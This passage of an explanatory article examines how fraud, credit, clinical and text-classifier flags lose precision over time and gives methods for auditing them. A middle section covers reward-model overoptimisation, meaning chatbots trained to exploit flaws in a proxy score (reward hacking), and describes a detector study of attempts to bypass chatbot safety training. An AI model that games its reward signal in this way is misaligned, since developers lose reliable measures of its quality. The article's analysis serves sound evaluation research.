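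*Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift* (Pande and Zeng, 2026) comes closer to separating optimism from loss over time, though only on simulated data. Its program picks up to four of ten candidate rules, which gives 385 possible sets. The chosen set must meet a minimum precision or recall. One method accepts a set if its measured result meets the minimum. A stricter method requires the lower end of a confidence interval to meet it, with a Bonferroni correction for the 385 sets.

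When nothing changed between selection and testing, the simple method's sets missed the minimum precision 21% of the time with 1,500 validation cases. None of the 1,962 sets that passed the strict method missed it, but 39% of the time no set passed. The strict method was no longer reliable when the test data came from later, changed months. In one setting with a 60% minimum, 67% of the simple method's sets and 30% of the strict method's sets fell short.

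### Fraudsters learn to avoid the rule

Suppose a rule flags orders above $500 to a new address. It flags 100 orders a week, 60 of them fraudulent. The fraudsters discover that orders of $480 go through, and they lower 50 of their 60 orders to that amount. The rule now flags 50 orders, only 10 of them fraudulent. Its precision has fallen from 60% to 20%, although there are as many frauds as before. A sudden cluster of frauds just under $500 would be good evidence that fraudsters had adapted to the rule.

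Fraudsters also get feedback sooner than merchants do. They know at once whether a payment went through, while the merchant often learns of a fraud only when the cardholder disputes the charge. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about fraud detection at the payment company Stripe, Manapat allows 60 days for disputes to arrive before using payments for training.

One response is to adapt continuously. *FraudFox* (2026) describes a system in live use at an online retailer that keeps re-weighting its fraud indicators and gives evidence exponentially less influence as it ages. Losses fell visibly after the retailer introduced it, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Another response is to anticipate fraudsters' strategies. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers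 these from payment histories and generates artificial frauds for training.

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, report that the precision of eBay's existing fraud model fell from 61% in April 2026 to 19% in May. Both figures are measured by value, with the threshold set to catch 80% of fraud by value. They attribute such swings to a shifting mix of fraud. A few very large payments may also have contributed, because the measure counts dollars. The data don't show how much of the change is due to adaptation.

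*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tracks fraud detectors over four successive periods. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 24% to 30%. The model that was never retrained fell from 0.27 to 0.20. The steepest decline came as the fraud rate dropped from 3.49% to 3.13%, but under the odds formula, that drop alone would lower a precision of 27% only to about 25%. Retraining raised the F1 score by 6% to 10% but did not stop the decline.

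Manapat warns against blaming fraudsters too quickly when a model gets worse, although he says they do change their behaviour. He describes a model that did much worse when the company retrained it a year later with the same method and features. He says the drop was so large because the new training data contained no outcomes for the payments the first model had blocked during that year.

### A declined payment has no outcome

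If the system declines a payment, nobody finds out whether the cardholder would have disputed it. Suppose a rule matches 100 payments and 70 are fraudulent, so its true precision is 70%. The system declines the 60 most suspicious, of which 55 are fraudulent, and accepts the other 40, of which 15 are fraudulent. An analyst who uses only the accepted payments will calculate a precision of 38%, while one who also counts every declined payment as fraud will get 75%.

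*Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) reports that declined payments are commonly counted as fraud, which trains later models on earlier models' mistakes. The first merchant in the ARMS study had about 14 times as many automatic declines as confirmed frauds. Counting those declines as fraud would have made about 93% of its fraud labels the system's own unverified decisions. Aparício and colleagues therefore left declined payments out of training, and didn't try to optimise that merchant's decline rules because they had no way to check the rules.

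Another approach is to estimate whether blocked payments were fraudulent. Qu and colleagues trained a new system on 2.06 million approved payments and 3.91 million blocked ones. For the blocked payments, a language model wrote a formula that rewards or penalises each decision, based mainly on the newest risk score. Over four later months, the new system had 55% precision at 80% recall, compared with 47% for the existing model. But precision can only be measured on payments with known outcomes, so this test can't show whether the estimates for blocked payments were right.

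### Letting a few flagged payments through

The direct remedy is to accept a small random share of the payments that the system would normally decline. In Manapat's worked example, 100,000 of a million payments score above the threshold, and the company lets 5% of them through. Of these 5,000 payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, so precision is about 80%. Because each released payment represents 20 flagged ones, the 4,000 frauds correspond to an estimated 80,000 above the threshold. Another 10,000 frauds score below it, so recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. For retraining, each released payment gets a weight of 20.

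Releasing 5% of flagged payments lets through 4,000 frauds that the system could have stopped, which at $100 each costs $400,000. A much smaller sample may be enough, because the accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of payments released, not their share of the total. Releasing 0.5% would cut the cost to $40,000 and raise the standard error of the precision only from 0.6 to 1.8 points. Reducing the share is less practical for a rule that flags 2,000 payments a month, because even 5% gives only 100 outcomes and a standard error of about four points.

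The company can also vary the chance of release. Manapat recommends releasing more payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. If payment $i$ has a probability $q_i$ of release and $y_i$ is 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\sum_i y_i/q_i}{\sum_i 1/q_i},$$

where the sums run over the released payments. Very small probabilities make this estimate erratic. If the chance of release is one in 1,000, a single legitimate payment counts as 1,000 false alarms.

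*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes similar schemes that favour payments with a low expected cost or an uncertain score. Insurers need the opposite pattern, because they learn whether a claim is fraudulent by investigating it rather than by letting it through. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that investigating only the most suspicious claims can give an insurer the wrong picture of fraud. It recommends choosing claims to investigate at random, with a probability that rises with predicted risk.

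### When the flag prevents the fraud

A declined payment has no recorded outcome, but a successful intervention can leave a misleading one, as with the blood-pressure warning in intensive care. Suppose a bank texts customers to confirm flagged payments. Some fraudsters give up at that point, no dispute follows, and the bank's records show no fraud. If $p$ is the share of flagged payments that would be fraudulent without the text, and $e$ is the share of those frauds that the text prevents, then

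$$\text{recorded precision}=p\,(1-e).$$

If $p$ is 60% and $e$ is 75%, recorded precision is 15%. An analyst who sees only that figure may delete the rule, and the frauds will return. A model retrained on these records would also score such payments as fairly safe.

A random comparison group solves this problem too. Suppose the bank sends no text for 100 randomly chosen payments out of 1,000 that the rule flagged. If 60 of those 100 are fraudulent, the rule's precision is about 60%. If 135 of the other 900 (15%) are fraudulent, the text prevents about three-quarters of the fraud. Withholding the text lets through about 45 frauds that the bank could have prevented. A hospital can't do the same, because it would have to withhold treatment from patients in danger.

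### Mortgage lenders who stopped asking questions

People can also make a model less accurate without trying to deceive anyone. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied American subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. Between 1997 and 2006, the share of new subprime loans that lenders sold on to investors rose from about 30% to almost 85%. A lender that sells a loan has much less reason to find out whether the borrower's job is secure than one that keeps it, because investors can't verify the lender's impressions and pay only for what is on paper, such as the credit score.

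The researchers fitted a logistic regression to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000. It predicted default within two years from the credit score, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, the interest rate, the type of loan and the level of documentation. They then applied it to later loans:

| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
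| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

Predicted defaults fell after 2001, partly because average credit scores rose. The model implied that 92% of the 2006 borrowers would avoid default, but 67% did. Rising defaults would tend to make a flag for risky borrowers more precise, so here they hurt the rules that approve loans.

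Falling house prices explain part of the gap. For the 2006 loans, refitting the model on data up to 2005 cut the error from 25.5 points to 15.1, and adding the actual change in house prices cut it to 6.1. No lender could have used either correction in 2006, because the two-year outcomes of the 2005 loans and the later house prices were still unknown.

The other evidence fits the incentive explanation. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 but 50% in 2006, which suggests that lenders were relying less on other information. In the refitted models, errors for 2006 were twice as large for borrowers with little documentation (20 points) as for those with full documentation (10 points). When the researchers repeated the test within the early period, predicting defaults on low-documentation loans from 1999 and 2000, the average error was about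 one point and not statistically significant. But they could not observe what lenders privately knew about borrowers, so the mechanism remains an inference.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, challenge lenders' incentives as a general explanation. They used mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including loans that lenders kept, and found that both logistic regression and machine-learning models could be very inaccurate on later loans, including after 2008, when the private market for bundled mortgages had almost vanished. They argue that the link between a borrower's features and later shocks, such as a fall in house prices, changes over time. Lenders' incentives may still have worsened the errors before 2007. Training on loans from a mix of good and bad economic times generally made the logistic regression more stable, but it did little for the random forest.

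## Reward models and text classifiers: the comparison with AI training

Fraudsters change their payments to avoid a rule. When developers train a chatbot to get a higher score, its answers change, and the score can become less accurate in a similar way, even though no one is trying to evade it. The score usually comes from a *reward model*, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer.

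To build one, developers show people pairs of answers to the same question and record which answer they prefer. The network learns to give each answer a score $r$ such that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. In *best-of-n sampling*, the chatbot writes $n$ answers to a question and a program returns the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning*, developers repeatedly adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

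### A gold model in place of people

The classic measurements of what happens next come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers couldn't afford enough human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a chatbot's answers to score well on a proxy, and checked the gold score of the results. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern they call *overoptimisation*.

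To measure the amount of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the optimised answers:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

Here $p(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ and $q(y)$ is its probability after optimisation. The KL is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. For best-of-n sampling, it equals $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. With 1,000 answers, that is 6.91 − 1.00, or 5.91.

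With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold scores closely followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The score is in standard deviations above the original chatbot's average. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly it erodes. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. With made-up values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$, the formula gives:

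| Answers to choose from | KL | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few answers, and the later decline is slow. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still fitted well when they tested its predictions up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so their scores stayed useful under more optimisation.

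Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on people's preferences, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods when GPT-4's verdicts replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

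### The same error as picking the best leaf

A reward score is an answer's real quality plus an error. Suppose the two are unrelated, follow normal distributions, and each have a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers will typically score about 4.6 points above average, with half of that excess coming from quality and half from error. The 200 loan leaves had no real differences, so the luckiest leaf's whole excess was error. In both cases, picking the highest value of a noisy score favours candidates with large positive errors.

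Gao and colleagues give the general formula. If quality has variance $V_q$, the error has variance $V_e$ and both average zero, then

$$\text{expected quality}=\text{score}\times\frac{V_q}{V_q+V_e}.$$

The *m-estimate* for leaves shrinks a rate towards the base rate in the same way, so we can use this formula to choose $m$. The sampling variance of a leaf's rate is $p(1-p)/n$, where $n$ is now the number of cases in the leaf. Substituting this for $V_e$ gives $m=p(1-p)/V_q$. If true default rates vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, $m$ should be 64. If they don't vary at all, $m$ is infinite and every leaf gets the base rate.

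*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) concludes that optimising against a reward model closely resembles choosing with imperfect information among random draws from a normal distribution. The highest of $N$ such draws is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above average when $N$ is large. The real gain from a longer search and the error that comes with it therefore both grow at this slow rate.

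### Why the gold score falls

Random error of this kind would only make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the gold score's fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may give higher scores to longer answers without limit, and the chatbot's answers will keep getting longer after the extra length has stopped helping.

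A larger search for rules can also reduce true precision. Suppose a few large leaves have a true default rate of 40%, and thousands of tiny ones have a true rate of 20%. A short search will probably pick a large leaf. A search through all the tiny ones will find a few with an observed rate of 100% by luck, and will pick one of those instead. But the analyst stops searching after choosing a leaf, then applies its conditions unchanged to borrowers that the rule had no part in producing. A chatbot in training, by contrast, keeps producing new answers, and each update moves them towards whatever the reward model scores highly.

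Testing on a holdout of old answers can fail to reveal this. Suppose the reward model greatly overrates a type of answer that the original chatbot gives once in 10,000 times. A holdout of 10,000 pairs contains about two such answers, so they barely affect the reward model's measured accuracy. Reinforcement learning could then make half of all answers this type. The resulting KL would be only about 3.9, the same as for choosing the best of 135 answers, yet a set of 135 original answers would contain one of this type only about 1% of the time. So a small KL doesn't guarantee safety, and Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different optimisation methods.

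A holdout of old answers is still useful for comparing reward models. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out pairs are also equally robust to optimisation. But the holdout can't show when a particular score will stop being reliable, so someone has to judge the optimised chatbot's answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system with held-out human judgements.

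Researchers disagree about what kind of failure this is. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as a distribution shift, a mismatch between the answers used to train the reward model and those the chatbot now writes. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* calls it a measurement problem rather than a generalisation problem, citing wordy, confident answers that score well without being more helpful. The difference matters because new labels can correct a reward model that mispredicts what people prefer, but they can't help if people prefer confident answers that are wrong. In the 2022 experiment, the gold model's scores were correct by definition, so the fall was a failure to generalise. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want.

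### More data, fresh labels and limits on training

More preference data helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They derive a limit on the achievable gain of roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of answer quality, $K$ is the maximum KL, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. In the experiments, the peak gold score rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which grows by only 40% when the data grow 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, a plain $\log M$ fitted almost equally well.

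The formula also implies that raising $K$ beyond $\log(pM)$ brings no further gain. With 300,000 comparisons and a $p$ of 1%, that limit is a KL of about 8, equivalent to choosing the best of roughly 8,000 answers. Nobody knows the real value of $p$, so the formula is a guide to how the limit should grow with the data, but it can't provide a usable setting. Aouad and colleagues also haven't tested it with human preferences or by actually training a chatbot.

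Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward during training. In the 2022 experiments, this had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given KL, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on the training settings.

Collecting fresh labels during training addresses the cause more directly. If developers divide the training into $k$ equal stages and build a new reward model for each, the reinforcement-learning formula implies a gain in the final gold score of

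$$\beta\,d\log k.$$

Each doubling of the number of stages, $k$, adds $0.69\,\beta d$. But Gao and colleagues derived this without testing it, and assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same at every stage. The formula must also fail for a large enough $k$, since it would otherwise imply unlimited gains. Fresh labels don't remove the part of the problem caused by ordinary noise.

A cheaper option is to reuse the old labels and give more weight to answers that the current chatbot would be likely to write. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* proposes this and argues that without such a correction, even unlimited training data may not lead to the best chatbot. But if the original chatbot almost never wrote answers like the current one's, a few labels get very large weights. The same happens in fraud detection with kinds of payments that were rarely released.

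### Averaging several reward models

If one reward model overrates an answer, others may score it correctly, so an average should be harder to inflate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how far this helps. For $J$ models whose errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

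If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones, and averaging a thousand only as much as averaging two. If $v$ is the variance of the average error and the errors are roughly normal, the score of the best of $n$ answers overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, apart from any constant offset. With 1,000 answers and a $\sigma$ of 1, this limit is 3.7 points for one model, 2.9 for five and 2.6 for a thousand.

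Disagreement among the models can't reveal the errors they share. If all five overrate long answers by the same amount, they give the same scores they would give if long answers really were better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can distinguish these two cases, so developers need an outside measure of quality. If they use one stronger reward model as that measure, its own errors look like an error shared by all the others. Two outside measures solve this if their errors are unrelated, which is unlikely for two similar language models.

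The same limit applies to risk models. Five models trained on one year's loans will share any error caused by unusual conditions in that year, so their agreement is not evidence that conditions will be the same the next year.

### Newspaper comments before and during the pandemic

Text classifiers are more like a risk rule than like a chatbot in training, because they judge text written by people. They lose accuracy as topics and language change. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, studied 256,173 reader comments on a German newspaper's website, of which moderators had rejected 6.6%. They trained one classifier on comments from the year before November 2019 and another on an equal number drawn from the whole period up to June 2020, then tested both on other comments from the last eight months of that period.

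| | November 2019 | June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, trained on earlier comments | 70.0% | 60.4% |
| Precision, trained on the whole period | 71.3% | 63.5% |
| F1 score, trained on earlier comments | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| F1 score, trained on the whole period | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The older classifier lost almost 10 points of precision, but the second lost nearly 8, so much of the fall may have come from comments that were harder to judge. The comparison probably understates the effect of old data, since only a third of the second classifier's training comments came from the test months. The gap in F1 scores widened much more, from 4 points to 10, mainly after the pandemic began, when "corona" went from a rare word to one of the most common new ones.

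These figures must be averages over accepted and rejected comments, not the precision of the flag itself. For any single class, the F1 score lies between precision and recall, but in June the older classifier's F1 score was below both. Justen and colleagues had also balanced the two groups across the data set, so rejected comments are far more common in it than in practice.

In a further test, they divided the comments into five four-month periods, trained a classifier on each, and tested it on the others. F1 scores fell by up to 0.31 on later periods but changed little or not at all on earlier ones. One reason may be that new stories build on old ones, so a later classifier's training data includes much of the earlier vocabulary. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry for language models trained on web text. Testing a new classifier on old records is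 therefore a poor substitute for waiting for later data, because it will usually overstate the classifier's stability.

### Hateful posts that became rarer

An earlier Italian study, which Justen and colleagues summarise, found even faster losses. The F1 scores of two hate-speech classifiers trained on tweets from 2015 to 2017 fell by 0.23 and 0.28 over six months of later tests. *HALTT* (2026), which presents a dictionary of hateful terms spanning more than a century, describes sharp drops in performance on text from distant periods as a consistent finding.

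*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 3,000 dated Reddit posts. GPT-4o, the best model, had an F1 score for detecting hateful posts that fell from 0.76 on the 2017 posts to 0.60 on the 2022 posts, even though its training data ran until October 2023, after the 2022 posts were written.

Most of the apparent effect of changing language probably came from hateful posts becoming less common in the sample. One small model apparently labelled every post as non-hateful, so its score on non-hateful posts depends only on how common those posts were. That score implies that hateful posts fell from about 50% of the sample in 2017 to 29% in 2022. Given those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while its false-positive rate rose from 31% to 36%. Its precision would have fallen from 72% to 48%, and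 the smaller share of hateful posts alone would have reduced it to 52%.

Di Bonaventura and colleagues also compared the models' ranking on the dated posts with their rankings on four standard undated tests. All four correlations were slightly negative, between −0.15 and −0.28, but with only 20 models every confidence interval included zero. This is some evidence that a high score on an undated test doesn't predict a high score on dated posts, but it doesn't show that models that do better on one do worse on the other.

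### Phishing, spam and harmful requests

A classifier's performance can fall sharply when the test data come from a different source as well as a different year. In *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, Fernando and Komninos (2026) trained a random forest on web addresses from 2016 to recognise phishing sites, which imitate trusted sites to steal information. It detected 86.3% of phishing addresses from the same year but only 56.9% of those from 2024, while its false-positive rate rose from 10.8% to 19.3%. If half of all addresses were phishing, its precision would have fallen from 89% to 75%.

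Age can't explain the whole loss, because detection was slightly worse for 2019 (56.2%) than for 2024, and clearly better for 2021 (65.9%). The data sets came from different collections. A forest trained and tested on 2021 data detected 78.4%, recovering about 12 of the 20 points that the 2016 model lost on that year's addresses. The remaining 8 points suggest that the 2021 collection was harder for any model of this type.

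A study cited in *SpaLLM-Guard* (2025) found that a text-message spam classifier's accuracy fell from 99% on an old public data set to 60% on recent spam. The recent set may have contained only spam, in which case the 60% is a detection rate and can't be compared directly with the 99%. *SpaLLM-Guard* also reports that a large language model fine-tuned on the same old messages held up much better on spam from 2020 to 2023.

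A language model may be less accurate on new text because its earlier score was inflated, rather than because text has changed over time. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) reports that one model was notably less accurate on previously unseen emails than on public data sets, and interprets this as a sign that the model's training data had included the public emails.

Detectors of harmful requests to chatbots provide cleaner evidence about the effect of time. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 attempts to bypass chatbots' safety training and 19,650 ordinary requests, dated February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of the attempts at first and 5.5% nine months later. An increase in missed attempts barely affects precision, so monitoring precision alone would not reveal it. If one request in 100 is harmful and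 the false-positive rate stays at 0.1%, precision falls only from 91.0% to 90.5%, although the detector misses more than 25 times as many harmful requests.

Piet and colleagues also retrained the detector every week on its own labels, with no new human labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.3% of the attempts, compared with 4% without retraining. This worked as well as retraining with human labels because the attempts changed gradually, so most new ones resembled ones the detector already recognised. The method fails on completely new types of attempt, because the detector labels them as harmless and is then trained on those labels. The test also assumes that the people making the attempts don't react to the detector.

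The size of the loss depends heavily on the task. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), the AUC of a classifier for questions on an online forum fell in a year from 0.76 to below 0.45, which is worse than guessing. Quarterly retraining kept it much more stable. By contrast, Holzinger and Colletti used data covering 25 years of scientific papers, and most of the models they trained to sort papers by subject lost only about three points of AUC on later papers.

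### Which lessons apply to a risk flag

Searching for a rule is similar to optimizing against a reward model. In both cases, a score that looked accurate on average can be badly wrong for the highest-scoring candidate, and a longer search increases the error. To correct it, developers and analysts both need new labels for what the search selected.

Reward models are a misleading comparison for precision lost over time, and text classifiers are a better one. A reward score can become unreliable within a single training run, even though people's preferences stay the same. A leaf can lose precision over five years without any further optimisation, because patients, treatments or billing rules have changed. Retraining a reward model every year would not prevent overoptimisation between retrainings, and a limit on KL divergence would not have kept the Chicago arrest predictions accurate.

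Fraud comes closest to combining the two problems, but fraudsters move towards payments that the rule fails to flag, so the main result is missed fraud. Training a chatbot instead builds up false positives among the top scores, because it moves the chatbot towards answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

New labels are also much easier to get for a chatbot. Developers can generate a thousand answers and have people compare them within a day, while a bank with 24-month loans has to wait two years for its labels.

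## How to audit a risk flag on later data

After two years, the bank has the outcomes it needs to measure how much precision its flag has lost. The calculation is easy, and most mistakes happen earlier, when the analyst decides which rule, cases and outcomes to use.

### The audit in order

1. Freeze the rule. The analyst writes down its exact conditions, including units, cut-offs and the treatment of missing values, and chooses the leaves to test before seeing any later outcomes. Someone who looks first and then tests the worst leaf will overstate the loss, for the same reason that the best leaf in training looks better than it is.
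2. Reconstruct what the system knew at the time of each decision. Databases overwrite old values. If staff correct an applicant's income after a default, the record now holds a figure that the lender never saw. A good check is to run the frozen rule on the reconstructed data and compare the results with the log of flags that it actually raised. Any mismatch means that the reconstruction is wrong or that the live system was running a different rule.
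3. Wait for the outcomes to mature. The analyst groups cases by the date of the decision and includes a month only when every case in it has had the full outcome period.
4. Apply one definition of the outcome to the training, holdout and later cases.
5. Calculate the precision of each leaf on all three sets, with intervals for the last two.

The third step is easy to get wrong with public data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses LendingClub data that contains only loans with a final outcome, so recent loans appear only if they ended early. To limit the bias, the paper tests its models only on the first 24 months after the training and reference periods. If the flag blocks cases, the audit also needs a random sample that the system let through.

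This is what the result might look like for one leaf:

| | Flagged | With the outcome | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 500 | 400 | 80% | – |
| Same-period holdout | 200 | 144 | 72% | 65% to 78% |
| Later period | 300 | 180 | 60% | 54% to 65% |

The optimism is 8 points and the time loss is 12 points (95% interval about 4 to 20). The training row has no interval because the search picked this leaf for its high rate, so an interval would be centred on an inflated number.

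Both losses are calculated from the holdout precision, so an error in it changes both. If the true precision in the training period was 69% and the holdout estimate was three points too high by chance, the true optimism is 11 points and the true time loss is 9.

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which is more reliable than the usual "plus or minus two standard errors" when a leaf is small or its precision is close to 100%. If all 20 cases in a leaf have the outcome, the usual method gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's runs from 84% to 100%.

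### How many flagged cases the audit needs

In the Dutch intensive care study, the 80% flag had a holdout precision of 88% and covered 9.2% of admissions. To detect a fall from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the number of flagged cases needed is

$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2.$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate, and $z_\beta$ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For a fall from 88% to 80%,

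$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\times0.325+0.842\times0.4}{0.08}\right)^2\approx119.$$

At 9.2% coverage, 119 flagged patients means about 1,300 admissions. The Dutch units admitted about 180 patients aged 80 or over each month between 2004 and 2009, so the audit would need about seven months of data:

| Precision falls from 88% to | Flagged patients needed | Admissions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 445 | 4,800 | 27 months |
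| 80% | 119 | 1,300 | 7 months |
| 75% | 48 | 520 | 3 months |

These figures assume the 88% is exact, but it comes from only 210 holdout patients and has a standard error of 2.2 points. Allowing for that error, an audit needs roughly 300 flagged patients, or a year and a half of admissions, to detect a fall to 80%. A larger initial holdout would have made every later audit faster.

### What one subset of 400 patients can show

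The Dutch researchers plotted their results in subsets of about 405 patients, each of which would contain about 37 flagged patients. If 30 of those 37 die, the measured precision is 81%, with an interval from 66% to 91%. That interval is consistent with either no change in precision or a very large loss.

A test on one such subset would raise an alarm if 28 or fewer of the 37 died. If precision had fallen to 80%, the test would raise an alarm only 31% of the time. Precision would have to fall to about 70% for the chance of an alarm to reach 80%.

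Most single leaves are even harder to judge. The leaf for planned surgery with low urine and low bicarbonate held about 1% of patients, or four per subset. If two of the four die, the interval for the death rate runs from 15% to 85%. Detecting a fall from 78% to 60% would take 37 patients from this leaf, or nearly two years of admissions.

Auditing leaves with few cases requires pooling results over a long period. While waiting for those results, many organisations monitor the features instead, because feature data is available immediately.

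### Alarms that need no outcomes

The *population stability index* is a common measure of this kind in banking. The analyst divides a feature or score into bands and compares the share of cases in each band then and now:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-e_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i},$$

where $e_i$ is the old share in band $i$ and $a_i$ is the new one. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. The old shares in this example are those of the Dutch holdout, and the new ones are invented:

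| Predicted risk | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 80% | 9.2% | 14% | 0.020 |
| 70% to 80% | 0.9% | 1% | 0.000 |
| 50% to 70% | 10.9% | 15% | 0.013 |
| below 50% | 79.0% | 70% | 0.011 |
| **Total** | | | **0.044** |

The number of flagged patients has risen by half, but the index is less than half of the lowest commonly used threshold. A hospital should track the flag's coverage directly, because the index mostly reflects the bands where no patients are flagged.

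The index can also raise an alarm when precision hasn't changed. Suppose a bank opens branches in a new region, and the region's share of applicants rises from 10% to 40%. The index for region is 0.54, far above the alarm level. But if flagged borrowers there default as often as flagged borrowers elsewhere, the flag is as precise as before.

The index can also stay near zero while precision falls, which is worse. For example, if a new treatment saves half of the patients in deep coma, the flag loses much of its precision even though the same kinds of patients keep arriving. Every feature has the same distribution as before, so no measure based on features alone can detect the loss.

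Fixed thresholds also do not adjust for sample size. Even if nothing has changed, chance differences give an index with $B$ bands and $n$ new cases an average of about $(B-1)/n$ when the old sample is large. With ten bands and 100 new cases, that average is 0.09, just below the first threshold.

Leest and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe such alarms as weakly correlated with actual losses of performance. The alarms are still useful for finding faults in the data, such as a field that has suddenly gone blank, and staff can use them to decide which cases to review first.

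### Testing after every outcome

Repeating the test as outcomes arrive raises the chance of a false alarm. If a bank tests each month's flagged cases separately at the 5% level, it has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in two years, even if precision never changes.

A *sequential test* keeps the total under control however often the analyst looks. A simple version works like a bet against the claim that precision is still 88%. It starts with a stake of 1 and updates it after each flagged patient:

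- If the patient dies, multiply the stake by 0.80/0.88, or 0.91.
- If the patient survives, multiply it by 0.20/0.12, or 1.67.

If precision is 88%, the average multiplier is $0.88\times0.91+0.12\times1.67=1$, so the bet is fair. A fair bet that starts at 1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 (Ville's inequality). A hospital that raises an alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however long it monitors the flag. If precision is above 88%, the chance is lower. To monitor all eleven leaves of the Dutch tree with the same overall guarantee, the hospital would raise the threshold for each leaf to 220.

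A test that allows looking at any time needs more patients. If precision has fallen to 80%, the stake has only a little over a 60% chance of reaching 20 within 119 flagged patients, by a rough calculation. It takes about 180 patients to reach the 80% chance that the single planned test has with 119.

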